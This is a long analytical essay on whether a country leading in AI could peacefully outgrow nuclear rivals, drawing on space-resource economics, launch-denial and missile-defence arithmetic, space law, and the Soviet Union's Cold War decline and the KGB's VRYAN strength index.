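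Even if countries were treated equally, with each claiming resources in proportion to its output, an existing lead could become permanent. If a leader with 90 per cent of world output claimed 90 per cent of the Sun's energy, its rivals could still copy its technology, but that would only help them make better use of the remaining 10 per cent. This works only if the leader is far ahead when countries make their claims. If industry doubles once a year and a single rival is nine months behind, the leader is 1.7 times as large and would claim 63 per cent.

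Davidson doesn't settle whether the first to arrive could take more than its share. It could do so without force if machines in space build copies of themselves and nobody limits how much each country takes. Two fleets of these machines that double at the same rate keep the same size ratio until the sunlight or material runs out, and that ratio then becomes the permanent division. A leader with 60 per cent of output starts out 1.5 times as large as everyone else combined. To finish with 90 per cent, it must be nine times as large, so it needs a head start long enough to grow by a further factor of six, or 2.6 doublings.

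| Final share of space | Head start if machines double every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 years | 8 months | 2.6 months |
| 99% | 6 years | 18 months | 6 months |

A nine-month lead would be enough for 90 per cent at the middle speed, and that is at the long end of estimates of America's AI lead over China. But the lead would have to be in machines that can mine, refine and build in space, and no country has such machines.

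A rival would also get little warning, because all the fleets together would be using less than 1 per cent of the sunlight just seven doublings before they used all of it.

### Rockets and good locations

The clearest American advantage is in space launch. SpaceX has carried more than 80 per cent of the mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, according to its prospectus, as reported by Fortune (2026). That is at least four times as much as everyone else combined, or two doublings. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), the closest competitors to Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, are three to five years behind, and China's comparable rocket, the Long March 9, probably won't fly before 2030.

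A launch lead of that length would be long enough for the 90 per cent row of the table even if machines doubled only once a year. However, SpaceX was still testing Starship when it published the prospectus in May 2026. Launch capacity also matters less once machines can copy themselves. A rival that landed a tenth as much machinery as the leader would be only 3.3 doublings behind, and could catch up if its machines copied themselves a little faster.

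Some locations are much better than others. Near the Moon's south pole, ridges in almost constant sunlight are close to dark craters that contain ice. Around Earth, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night and rarely enters the planet's shadow, so its panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground. Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, list nine planned constellations of orbital data centres (satellites that run AI on solar power), seven of which would use dawn-dusk or similar orbits. They warn that approving very large constellations could restrict access for later operators, because the existing rules deal mainly with radio interference and may not address physical crowding.

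Arriving first might be worth less around the Sun, because a latecomer could put its panels closer in and shade the leader's, as long as the equipment could withstand the heat. Even after occupying a good orbit first, the leader would then have to defend its sunlight.

### Shutting others out

A leader could try to stop anyone from following it into space by filling low Earth orbit with debris after its own machines had left. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse examined whether this would work. At orbital speed, a fragment a few millimetres across can destroy a spacecraft.

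Moorhouse estimates the expected number of collisions per launch by multiplying the density of dangerous fragments by the rocket's cross-section, its speed relative to the debris and the time it spends among them. A rocket leaving Earth crosses the crowded zone in about eight minutes, so the figure today is 0.0000005, or one lost rocket in two million launches. Satellites are in far more danger because they stay in the zone for years. Even if accidental collisions set off a runaway chain reaction, a pessimistic estimate is 0.25 collisions per launch. About 78 per cent of rockets would then get through, and each successful launch would cost 28 per cent more.

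Deliberately released pellets could do more. With enough of them to cause ten expected collisions per launch, only one rocket in 22,000 would survive. Moorhouse says 6,000 tons would be enough, but his formula gives about 60,000 tonnes, which would take about 400 Starship flights. He also thinks the real requirement could be 10 to 1,000 times higher than his worst-case assumptions imply. The debris would keep falling back to Earth, so the leader would have to replace it.

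Shielding would probably defeat this strategy. A thin outer sheet breaks up an incoming fragment, and a second wall stops the pieces. Moorhouse estimates that making the second wall two-thirds of a centimetre thick would stop nearly all dangerous fragments and would add about ten tonnes to a rocket the size of a Falcon 9. He expects other countries to notice the launches and attack the launch sites, which are hard to hide. The debris would also destroy satellites used to detect missile launches and verify compliance with arms treaties, and he thinks losing them could make a first strike more tempting.

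So creating debris is a poor way to seize space, and it would turn peaceful growth into an attack on every country with satellites. Moorhouse adds that a leader wouldn't need to block anyone, because it could grow faster than the rest and use the resources first.

### What the law allows

All nine nuclear-armed states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It leaves space free for every country to explore and use, and forbids states from appropriating it "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do there. A rival could therefore hold the US government responsible for what SpaceX does in space, even though Elon Musk alone would have about 82 per cent of the votes after the company's share sale, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

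States disagree about whether a company that digs up lunar ice owns it. The United States says it does. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own, use and sell whatever they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, and declares that the country claims no sovereignty by allowing this. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Critics reply that ice, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself, so a miner that removes all the ice from a site has appropriated the only thing that made the site valuable.

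The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States introduced in 2020 and more than fifty countries have signed. They adopt the American view and provide for temporary "safety zones" around each operation, where others should avoid interfering. A safety zone around the best ice could keep rivals out without anyone claiming the land. China and Russia haven't signed, and the head of Russia's space agency at the time compared the plan to the invasion of Iraq. The Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty, would make lunar resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China haven't joined it.

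Sunlight is harder to protect than ice because a country can use it up without owning it. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to show due regard for one another and to consult before causing harmful interference, but it doesn't limit how much energy one country may collect. A leading country could probably take nearly all the sunlight without clearly breaking the law. It could also withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, the time one doubling takes at Davidson's initial rate.

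### Plans as of late 2026

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator that assigns radio frequencies, to launch up to a million orbital data centres. The company described the system as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses the full power of its star (FCC, 2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the regulator approved the application on 25 November. SpaceX has to launch one satellite by 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. In May there were about 15,000 active satellites of all kinds.

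Three other American companies have applied to launch nearly 160,000 more satellites. The largest Chinese plan on Shi and Christensen's list, the Three-Body constellation, would have 2,800. Twelve of its satellites are already working, and they have run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit. The American numbers count permissions and applications, so they overstate the gap.

SpaceX has also described its prospects differently to the regulator and to investors. It told the regulator in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that the system would deliver "unprecedented computing power". Shi and Christensen point out that its filings for investors describe unproven technology that may not be commercially viable.

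The main obstacle is the price of launching, which is now roughly $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost about the same as those on Earth if the launch price fell to $100 per kilogram. To reach that price, SpaceX would have to fly each Starship about ten times. If this takes until 2030, the first large batch of satellites, deployed in 2031, would need 1,095 launches and provide about 4 gigawatts of computing, equal to about 0.02% of the world's present energy use. Companies may have built 100 gigawatts on the ground by then. The same analysis, which assumes no dramatic acceleration from AI, finds that space could still host much of the new computing capacity built during the 2030s.

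Plans for the Moon are even further from an industrial economy. In March, NASA's *Ignition* (2026) introduced a phased plan for a lunar base. The agency expects to spend $30 billion and have a permanent base at the south pole by 2036, according to Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans* (2026). The first phase, which runs to 2028, involves 25 launches and 21 landings but only about 4 tonnes of cargo, Good Morning America reports. Larger cargo landers and two crewed missions a year would follow between 2028 and 2031, according to The Space Review. China and Russia plan their own station near the south pole by the mid-2030s.

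SpaceX is more ambitious, saying in its prospectus that a lunar presence would enable "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth" (quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*). Adding a terawatt every year would match the world's current energy use in 19 years. Even that much power would be a negligible fraction of the Sun's output, so a country could capture a large share of that output only with self-replicating machines.

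### Why satellites near Earth matter first

Nuclear rivals have more reason to worry about what a large industry in low Earth orbit could do to their missiles than about their share of the Sun's energy, which need not concern them much yet.

Finding the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles requires frequent images and fast analysis. According to Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026), satellites that process data on board can react without first sending everything to the ground. A large fleet of orbital data centres could analyse images of a whole country in this way. The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) describes China's Three-Body constellation as part of a broader military and intelligence strategy, and urges the United States to judge orbital computing by its military value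 as well as its cost. SpaceX already sells a military version of its Starlink communications satellites. If each side sees the other's data centres as military equipment, each will find it hard to present its own as ordinary business.

Missile defence would be more alarming still. An interceptor in orbit has only a few minutes to hit a missile before the missile's engines burn out. If it flies at 4 kilometres per second for 150 seconds, it can reach anything within 600 kilometres. That range covers about a five-hundredth of the area around the Earth at an altitude of 500 kilometres, so keeping one interceptor within range of a launch site at all times would take about 500 of them, which is one reason such defences have always looked so expensive. But if each of a million evenly spread satellites carried an interceptor, nearly 2,000 would be in range at any moment, several times the number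 of long-range missiles any country keeps on land.

SpaceX has proposed nothing like this, and a computing satellite can't shoot anything down. But a country that could build and launch a million of them could also build and launch interceptors. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but allows conventional interceptors, and it gives states no right to inspect one another's satellites. The United States already plans to put interceptors in orbit as part of Golden Dome, a missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. Russia and China jointly condemned the project in May 2025 as deeply destabilising.

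Missile interceptors could also keep a rival out of space, since a rocket carrying mining robots looks much like a missile while it climbs. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* suggests that militaries are probably already considering how to block launches this way as part of missile defence. Interceptors can also attack satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* finds that a country able to build missile defences has most of what it needs to build anti-satellite weapons, and that a satellite can be an easier target than a missile.

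A rival would therefore be most likely to object when an orbital shield was close to working, probably decades before anyone had used a noticeable share of the Sun's energy. A leader could reduce the danger by building further from Earth, where nearly all the energy is. A factory in the asteroid belt, for example, couldn't track mobile missile launchers. But current plans put the data centres about 500 to 2,000 kilometres up, where they would be most useful for surveillance or defence.

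### The reported Russian weapon

The closest real example of a nuclear response to a rival's lead in orbit is a Russian programme that the United States made public in February 2024. The White House said Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. American officials later said the weapon would carry a nuclear device and linked it to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up.

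The existence and orbit of the satellite Cosmos 2553 are well established. Russia says it tests electronics in high radiation, but American officials have called that implausible for its orbit. President Putin has said Russia opposes putting nuclear weapons in space, but in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on doing so. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, and China abstained. The nuclear weapon remains an allegation, since the United States announced its conclusion without publishing the intelligence behind it.

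Such a weapon would work against satellites. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the lingering radiation disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. A Pentagon official told Congress in 2024 that a Russian detonation could make low orbit unusable for perhaps a year.

Russia would lose much less from this than the United States. Starlink alone accounts for about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Brookings, and Russia has comparatively few. An explosion in space would not directly kill anyone, so threatening one might be more believable than threatening to destroy a city. That would make the weapon well suited to nuclear brinkmanship.

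If the allegation is true, it shows that a nuclear state may prepare a nuclear attack on infrastructure that a private company built mostly for civilian customers. It is weaker evidence that a state would do so because a rival was growing. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since the Russian invasion, and in 2022 a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that commercial satellites used in this way could be legitimate targets for retaliation. Russia seems to object to American satellites helping to kill its soldiers, and it might have cared much less about the same number of satellites used only to sell internet access.

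The weapon would also have a limited reach. It could ruin the million data centres that SpaceX plans to put in low orbit, but not a factory on the Moon. Spacecraft on their way there would pass through the radiation quickly and probably survive.

### Resources that belong to nobody

A leader could reply to these fears that an asteroid is nobody's territory, and that mining one takes nothing from Russia or China. Past behaviour gives this some support. The Soviet Union didn't threaten war when Americans landed on the Moon. Russia and China answered the Artemis Accords by refusing to sign and planning their own base. So far, states that object to a rival's lead in space have competed with it, protested, or prepared weapons against its satellites, and none has threatened the rival's cities over the Moon. But these disputes involved very little wealth, so they are weaker evidence of what a government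 would do if it expected to be shut out of nearly everything for good.

The reply is strong where territory is concerned. A rival that loses its chance at the asteroids loses something it never had, and few governments would risk their capital city for sunlight that only later generations might have used. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a state with little to save would accept only about a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe.

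It is weaker as an answer to fears about security, because resources that are distant today could become power on Earth later. One per cent of the Sun's output is 22 million times the sunlight that reaches this planet, and a rival cannot know what weapons an economy of that size could build. Davidson suggests that the leader might credibly commit to not infringing on other countries' sovereignty. He doesn't explain how, and such a commitment is hardest to make credible when one side is about to become millions of times stronger than the other.

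A rival would still have some protection. As long as the leader's people lived on Earth, a surviving nuclear arsenal could kill many of them, whatever the leader owned in space. A leader that could build throughout the solar system would also have little to gain from taking territory such as Siberia. These are better reasons to expect restraint than any promise, but both would be weaker if the leader found a reliable way to stop warheads.

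The rival would have its best chance to stop the expansion early, while the machines in space still needed parts from Earth, because launch sites are few and easy to hit. Once the machines could make everything they needed, the rival could still punish the leader but could no longer stop the expansion. The leader might then be using less than a millionth of the Sun's energy, and the rival would have to risk its own cities when most of the solar system still looked unused.

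## The Soviet Union's relative decline

The Soviet Union is the only nuclear superpower that has ever fallen steadily behind its main rival. In 1961 its Communist Party pledged in its official programme to overtake American production by the end of the decade. Over the next thirty years, Soviet growth slowed, its technology fell behind, and its leaders gave up most of what they controlled abroad. In 1989 they left Afghanistan and let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe. They accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990, and in 1991 the Warsaw Pact and then the Soviet Union itself dissolved. Soviet leaders had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads throughout this retreat, but never used them to demand that the United States stop growing.

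The Soviet Union's relative decline is the best historical evidence that a country can peacefully outgrow a nuclear rival. The strength of this evidence depends on how far behind the Soviet Union really fell and why its leaders tolerated the decline.

### How large the Soviet economy was

Soviet planners set prices, and official statistics exaggerated output, so Western economists had to make their own estimates. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the former CIA analyst Noren describes how the agency rebuilt the national accounts from Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers. The economic historian Angus Maddison later produced a widely used alternative. The table gives Soviet output as a share of American output.

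| Year | CIA | Maddison |
|---|---|---|
| About 1960 | 48% | 41% |
| 1970 | 57% | 44% |
| 1975 | 58% | 44% |
| Early 1980s | 55% | 40% |
| About 1990 | 51% | 34% |

The CIA figures come from reports of different dates, which don't quite agree. Marc Trachtenberg cites those for 1961, 1975 and 1983 in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018). The 1970 figure is a later estimate, which *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) gives as the all-time peak. The last figure, from the agency's *World Factbook*, is for 1989. Both columns show the Soviet Union gaining in the 1960s, stalling in the 1970s and then losing ground. Maddison's figure was down to 32 per cent by 1991.

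Much of the uncertainty about the level comes from the choice of prices. Each country tends to make more of what is cheap at home, so its output looks larger when valued at the other country's prices. Suppose the United States makes ten units of steel and ten computers, and the Soviet Union makes eight units of steel and one computer. If both goods cost the same in the United States, Soviet output at American prices is 9/20 of the American total, or 45 per cent. If a computer costs four times as much as a unit of steel in the Soviet Union, Soviet output at Soviet prices is 12/50, or 24 per cent. Both figures are valid, and the CIA took their geometric mean, which here would be 33 per cent.

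The CIA's *Rubles Versus Dollars* points out that comparisons between the United States and Italy had about as wide a spread, so odd Soviet prices can't be the whole explanation. MacEachin (1996), in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, admits that the agency once published a single figure of nearly 60 per cent when its ruble and dollar comparisons were more than 25 points apart. Figures of roughly 49 per cent in rubles and 74 per cent in dollars would produce a mean of 60 per cent with a gap of that size. MacEachin adds that the CIA almost certainly allowed too little for the poor quality of Soviet goods.

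Maddison called the CIA's estimates of Soviet *growth* the best available. His ratios are lower mainly because he used different purchasing-power comparisons to convert Soviet output into dollars. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the agency of making the Soviet economy look three times its real size. Trachtenberg finds the evidence for this weak. The CIA put defence at about 15 per cent of Soviet output, so if the economy had been only a third as large, the same forces would have taken up nearly half of it in peacetime.

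### What Soviet leaders knew

Soviet leaders knew about the problem, and Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, dates their awareness to the late 1960s. Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1982 are full of worried remarks about the country's relative power, according to the historian Mark Kramer. Vadim Medvedev, a Politburo member under Mikhail Gorbachev, recalled that the leadership assumed industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and that real incomes had fallen.

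Soviet military leaders worried most about electronics. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff from 1977 to 1984, warned that computers, sensors and precision guidance were making conventional weapons almost as destructive as small nuclear ones, and that Soviet industry could not keep up. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later wrote that Ogarkov told him in 1983 that American children played with computers while many offices in the Soviet defence ministry had none. Ogarkov thought catching up would take an economic revolution, and he wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution.

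He had grounds for concern. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made nearly 8.7 million. General Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, recalled a plan for a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the one that had built the Soviet bomb. But, as Brooks and Wohlforth point out, the country had last made such an effort in the 1950s, when its economy was growing fastest.

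### Why they retreated

One explanation is that a secure arsenal made decline easier to accept. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry argue in *Pushing and pulling* that nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from the fear of invasion and that parity with the West made it feel safer still. The timing of the worst crises fits this explanation. Nikita Khrushchev made nuclear threats over Suez and Berlin and put missiles in Cuba when the Soviet economy seemed to be catching up but the country's long-range arsenal was far behind. By the late 1970s the arsenal had reached parity and the economy was slipping, and no confrontation on the scale of Cuba followed.

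The Soviet arsenal changed little in the 1980s, so it can't explain why the retreat came when it did. Brooks and Wohlforth grant that the arsenal gave Moscow a margin of safety, but they explain the retreat mainly by cost. They cite estimates that defence took 15 to 20 per cent of output. Foreign aid took another 2 per cent, and Eastern Europe paid for subsidised Soviet oil and raw materials with goods that nobody else would have bought at a decent price.

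Their best evidence comes from conservatives, who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, said years later that the country had "simply lacked the power" to oppose the whole of NATO. Hindsight may have influenced such recollections. Igor Belousov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission, told colleagues that, given the state of the economy, they could accept a two-to-one disadvantage in strategic arms, or worse. His remark is harder to dismiss because a Soviet diplomat wrote it down at the time.

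In the theory of preventive war, decline is a reason to fight. Wohlforth argues that standard realist theories, which explain foreign policy by relative power, predicted the opposite for the Soviet Union, because the weaker of two superpowers did best to appease the stronger. The Soviet Union was a challenger that had never come close to matching the leader, whereas Britain before 1914 was a leading power in relative decline and could hope that its rivals would quarrel among themselves. An AI leader's nuclear rivals would mostly be challengers like the Soviet Union.

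If cost drove the retreat, the retreat should have begun before Gorbachev, and to some extent it did. In December 1981, with the Polish government losing control to the trade union Solidarity, the Politburo ruled out sending troops. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said this would hold "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". Trachtenberg believes him and suggests that the decisive change in policy had already happened under Leonid Brezhnev. Kramer doubts this and thinks neither Brezhnev nor Andropov would ever have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps, although both knew about the decline.

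The third explanation is that Gorbachev's beliefs and choices were decisive. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, faults Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting the "new thinkers", the reformers who wanted a different relationship with the West. The CIA's forecasts lend him some support. Its analysts had followed the slowdown closely for years, yet in 1984 they thought it unlikely to produce significant liberalisation, or leaders with very different aims abroad, by 1990. So the economic trend alone did not make the outcome obvious to them. Gorbachev's rise was not certain either. MacEachin recalls that shortly before the succession in 1985, the American embassy thought the Moscow party boss, Viktor Grishin, was the leading contender.

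Finally, Soviet leaders long believed that they could reverse the decline. Gorbachev first raised planned military spending for 1986 to 1990 and escalated the war in Afghanistan, apparently expecting faster growth to pay for both. He turned to large unilateral cuts, starting with half a million troops, only in 1988, when that growth had clearly failed to appear. Even then he hoped that the Soviet Union would end up as one of two superpowers in a world without opposing alliances. By the time he saw that this would not happen, he had little left to bargain with.

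These explanations are compatible, but some account for nuclear restraint better than others. Economic pressure explains why Moscow wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but not why a government with so many warheads never tried to frighten its rival into slowing down. Moscow's arsenal and its hope of recovery are better explanations, since a government that feels safe and expects to catch up has no reason to take that risk. Gorbachev's character probably mattered most at the end, when the hope of recovery had gone.

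### The Strategic Defense Initiative

American weapons alarmed Moscow far more than American growth did. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences, some of them in space, that would stop missiles in flight. Andropov, the Soviet leader, accused the Americans of "inventing new plans on how to unleash a nuclear war" (quoted in Fischer 1997, *A Cold War Conundrum*). The Soviets feared that a shield too leaky to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. The announcement came during a war scare, after the KGB had concluded that world trends were turning against the Soviet Union.

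Gorbachev first tried to negotiate limits on SDI. On 4 October 1986 he told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because it was "already at the limit of our capabilities". A week later, at a summit in Reykjavik, he offered Reagan deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the Americans kept SDI in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

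The Soviet Union also prepared technical responses. Engineers built a test model of an orbital laser platform, which failed to reach orbit in May 1987. Scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov argued that decoys, extra warheads and faster-burning missiles could defeat a missile shield for a small fraction of its cost. As SDI made slow progress, this view gained support. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He signed that treaty in December, even though it required the Soviet Union to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States.

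Velikhov's group was probably right about the economics. Noren cites American studies from the 1960s which estimated that, for each extra dollar the Soviets spent on attack, the United States would have to spend one dollar on defence to protect 40 per cent of its industry, two to protect 60 per cent and three to protect 70 per cent. The American economy was roughly twice the size of the Soviet one, so if each country had spent the same share of output, the United States could have protected about 60 per cent of its industry, which would not have been an adequate defence. An AI leader with a far larger economy than its rivals could afford much more protection.

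*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the cost of the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse. That is plausible, but there is little sign that SDI or the wider American build-up caused a sudden jump in the burden. In constant prices, the CIA put Soviet defence spending at 14 to 16 per cent of output from 1960 to 1990. Spending did grow faster from 1985 to 1987, and Noren leaves open how much the American build-up contributed. Even a steady 15 per cent would have become harder to bear as growth slowed, because smaller increases in output left less extra for everything else.

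### How an AI-driven gap would differ

In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. At that pace, the Soviet economy would take 70 years to halve in size relative to America's. On Maddison's figures, it lost a little under a quarter of its relative size between 1975 and 1990. If an AI leader's output doubled every year, a rival with no growth would lose the same share in less than five months.

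The Soviet loss was also small by the standards of the theory. The Soviet share of the two countries' combined output fell from about 31 per cent to about 26 per cent. If output is a fair measure of what was at stake, Soviet leaders stood to lose about 5 per cent of the total, and in the earlier brinkmanship example a state in that position would accept at most a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The theory therefore predicts their restraint, which is weak evidence of how a rival would act if it expected its share to fall from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

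The Soviet Union's last three years are stronger evidence, because by then its losses were rapid and large. Moscow lost its allies, its position in Germany and finally the other Soviet republics. The plotters who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and for about three days he had no access to his nuclear launch controls. These hard-liners were watching a superpower fall apart, but they made no nuclear demand of the West.

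The immediate causes of the Soviet decline were mostly domestic. Noren lists falling oil prices, the Chernobyl disaster, an earthquake in Armenia and several years of bad weather for farming. Gorbachev also made mistakes, including an anti-alcohol campaign that cut tax revenue and reforms that dismantled central planning before markets could replace it. In 1991 the republics refused to support the union's budget. Washington could not have fixed any of these problems, even under threat, so it is hard to see what Soviet leaders could have demanded. A rival falling behind in AI might have a much clearer target, such as the leader's data centres or its controls on chips.

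The precedent for technology controls is more reassuring. For four decades the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, the closest historical parallel to the controls on AI chips. Moscow responded with espionage and later with concessions. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, Soviet officials recognised that only a more moderate foreign policy would get the restrictions relaxed. Stealing had become less useful as technology grew more complicated, and Vladimir Putin, a KGB officer at the time, later described his colleagues' frustration that Soviet industry couldn't use what they stole. Although the Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower, it never threatened war to end the embargo. It might have been less patient if the embargo had seemed likely to decide the rivalry permanently.

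Until about 1988, Soviet leaders could think that better management would close the gap. Early in an AI boom, a rival could also hope to catch up, since models can be copied and growth may level off. That hope would be much harder to sustain once the leader was 50 times larger and still accelerating. The rival might then lose as much confidence in one year as the Soviet leadership lost in ten, while its arsenal was still intact.

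Another difference is that an AI leader's growth could directly threaten its rival's second-strike capability. The American lead of the 1980s never came close to doing this, although SDI worried the Soviet general staff. Moscow kept its equal standing in nuclear weapons despite its economic decline. In July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, Gorbachev and President Bush signed the START treaty, which set the same limit of 6,000 strategic warheads for each side.

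The United States also made defeat fairly easy to accept. It sent no troops eastwards as the Soviet army withdrew, and in the summer of 1991 Bush publicly warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". Deudney and Ikenberry describe the settlement as one of accommodation, restraint and integration. They also report that many Russians think the United States has since gone back on it, mainly by enlarging NATO. Whether or not that complaint is fair, it illustrates the commitment problem, because the next nuclear state offered such a settlement will know how Russians view this one.

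### What survived the collapse

Nuclear weapons could not prevent shortages in Soviet shops or keep Lithuania in the union, and Moscow lost about half of the population it had governed. But nobody invaded Russia while it was weak, and by 1996 it had collected all the Soviet warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia's output kept falling for most of the 1990s. The American economy is now fifteen times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, but the gap is much smaller by the purchasing-power measures used for the Soviet period.

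Russia's influence abroad shrank, as the argument for outgrowing implies it would. Russia could not stop NATO from bombing Serbia in 1999 or from admitting three former Soviet republics in 2004. But the country inherited the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons when the Soviet government fell, and nobody has been able to dictate to it within its borders. The collapse is therefore a poor precedent for the idea in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* that one can disempower a nuclear state by outlasting it.

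The Soviet Union's secure nuclear arsenal protected its territory but not its regime. The party lost power and its leaders lost their offices. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who had helped negotiate the arms cuts, hanged himself after the failed coup, leaving a note that said everything he had worked for was gone. Rulers who care most about staying in power may therefore draw a harsher lesson from the Soviet case than Western writers do. Xi Jinping reportedly told Chinese officials in 2012 that when the Soviet party fell, nobody had been man enough to stand up and resist.

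## The KGB's numerical index of Soviet strength

In the early 1980s, while Soviet leaders still hoped to reverse their country's decline, the KGB used a computer model to score the Soviet Union's combined strength against an American score of 100. The model's designers treated any score below 40 as dangerous. This appears to be the only documented case of a nuclear state putting a number on how far it could safely fall behind.

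Nearly all the evidence comes from one American report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), which reviewed how American intelligence had handled Soviet fears of a nuclear attack. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The government declassified the report in 2015, with many passages blacked out.

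### What the number measured

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The agency had told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without one. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It held 40,000 weighted elements, covering the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month. The board never saw the individual elements, so it could not tell how the model weighted economic factors against military ones.

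The United States always scored 100, so the index measured relative strength. The Soviet Union's score could fall even while the country grew, if the United States grew faster.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

Some in the KGB at first expected technical progress to raise the score. The 1984 figure is the only actual score in the declassified text. It falls between the CIA's and Maddison's estimates of relative Soviet output at the time, although the index included much more than output.

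If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board then writes that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors removed the start of that sentence, which may have named a source or qualified the claim. In its summary, the board writes only that a pre-emptive attack "might be justified" at that point. The board also found that the model apparently had no connection to military plans, and it had no evidence that the Politburo ever made contingency plans based on the scores. Much of the next passage, which begins with "Nevertheless", is also censored.

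### What the KGB wanted to know

The KGB built the index to judge when the United States might be tempted to strike first. Its analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it had decisive overall superiority. They could have accepted American growth itself if they had been sure that Soviet weapons would survive an attack, or that none was planned.

The KGB's assumption would still be a problem for a peaceful AI leader. The index counted economic strength, so the leader could push a rival towards the danger level through economic growth alone.

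Soviet forces were vulnerable at the time. American simulations that imitated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. By Waltz's reasoning, 1,500 warheads would deter anyone, but Soviet planners wanted enough to achieve their military objectives. They also feared that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would kill the leadership before it could order a reply, since they calculated that the missiles would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, but it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

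Even a government that accepted the KGB's assumption would have needed more than a low score to justify striking first. Suppose that the Soviet Union would lose 90 per cent of everything it valued in a nuclear war if it struck first, and all of it if the Americans did. Striking first would then reduce its expected loss only if the chance of an American attack were above 90 per cent. A score of 39 might show that the Americans were more tempted to attack, but hardly that they were that likely to.

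### Operation RYAN

The KGB needed observers to find out whether an attack was coming. Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched Operation RYAN (the same acronym without the word for "surprise") in May 1981. Officers abroad looked for signs of preparation for war, including changes to the aircraft from which President Reagan would command, movements of gold and rare paintings, and appeals for blood donors. A KGB catalogue from the mid-1980s listed 292 such signs, some of them concerning the White House car park, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence files with commentary.

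The operation tended to confirm the fears behind it. From February 1983 the London station had to report every two weeks even if it had nothing new. In March 1984 a junior officer sent Moscow an urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. Headquarters also praised the station for reporting on a local blood-donor campaign. The London political officers who did most of this work did not believe an attack was near, but they sent what Moscow asked for.

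It is unclear whether these observations ever affected the score. In his commentary in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, the former CIA officer Benjamin Fischer finds no sign that the KGB ranked or weighted the 292 indicators. The files do not show whether any number of them would have triggered an alarm, so the threshold of 40 applies only to the model's score.

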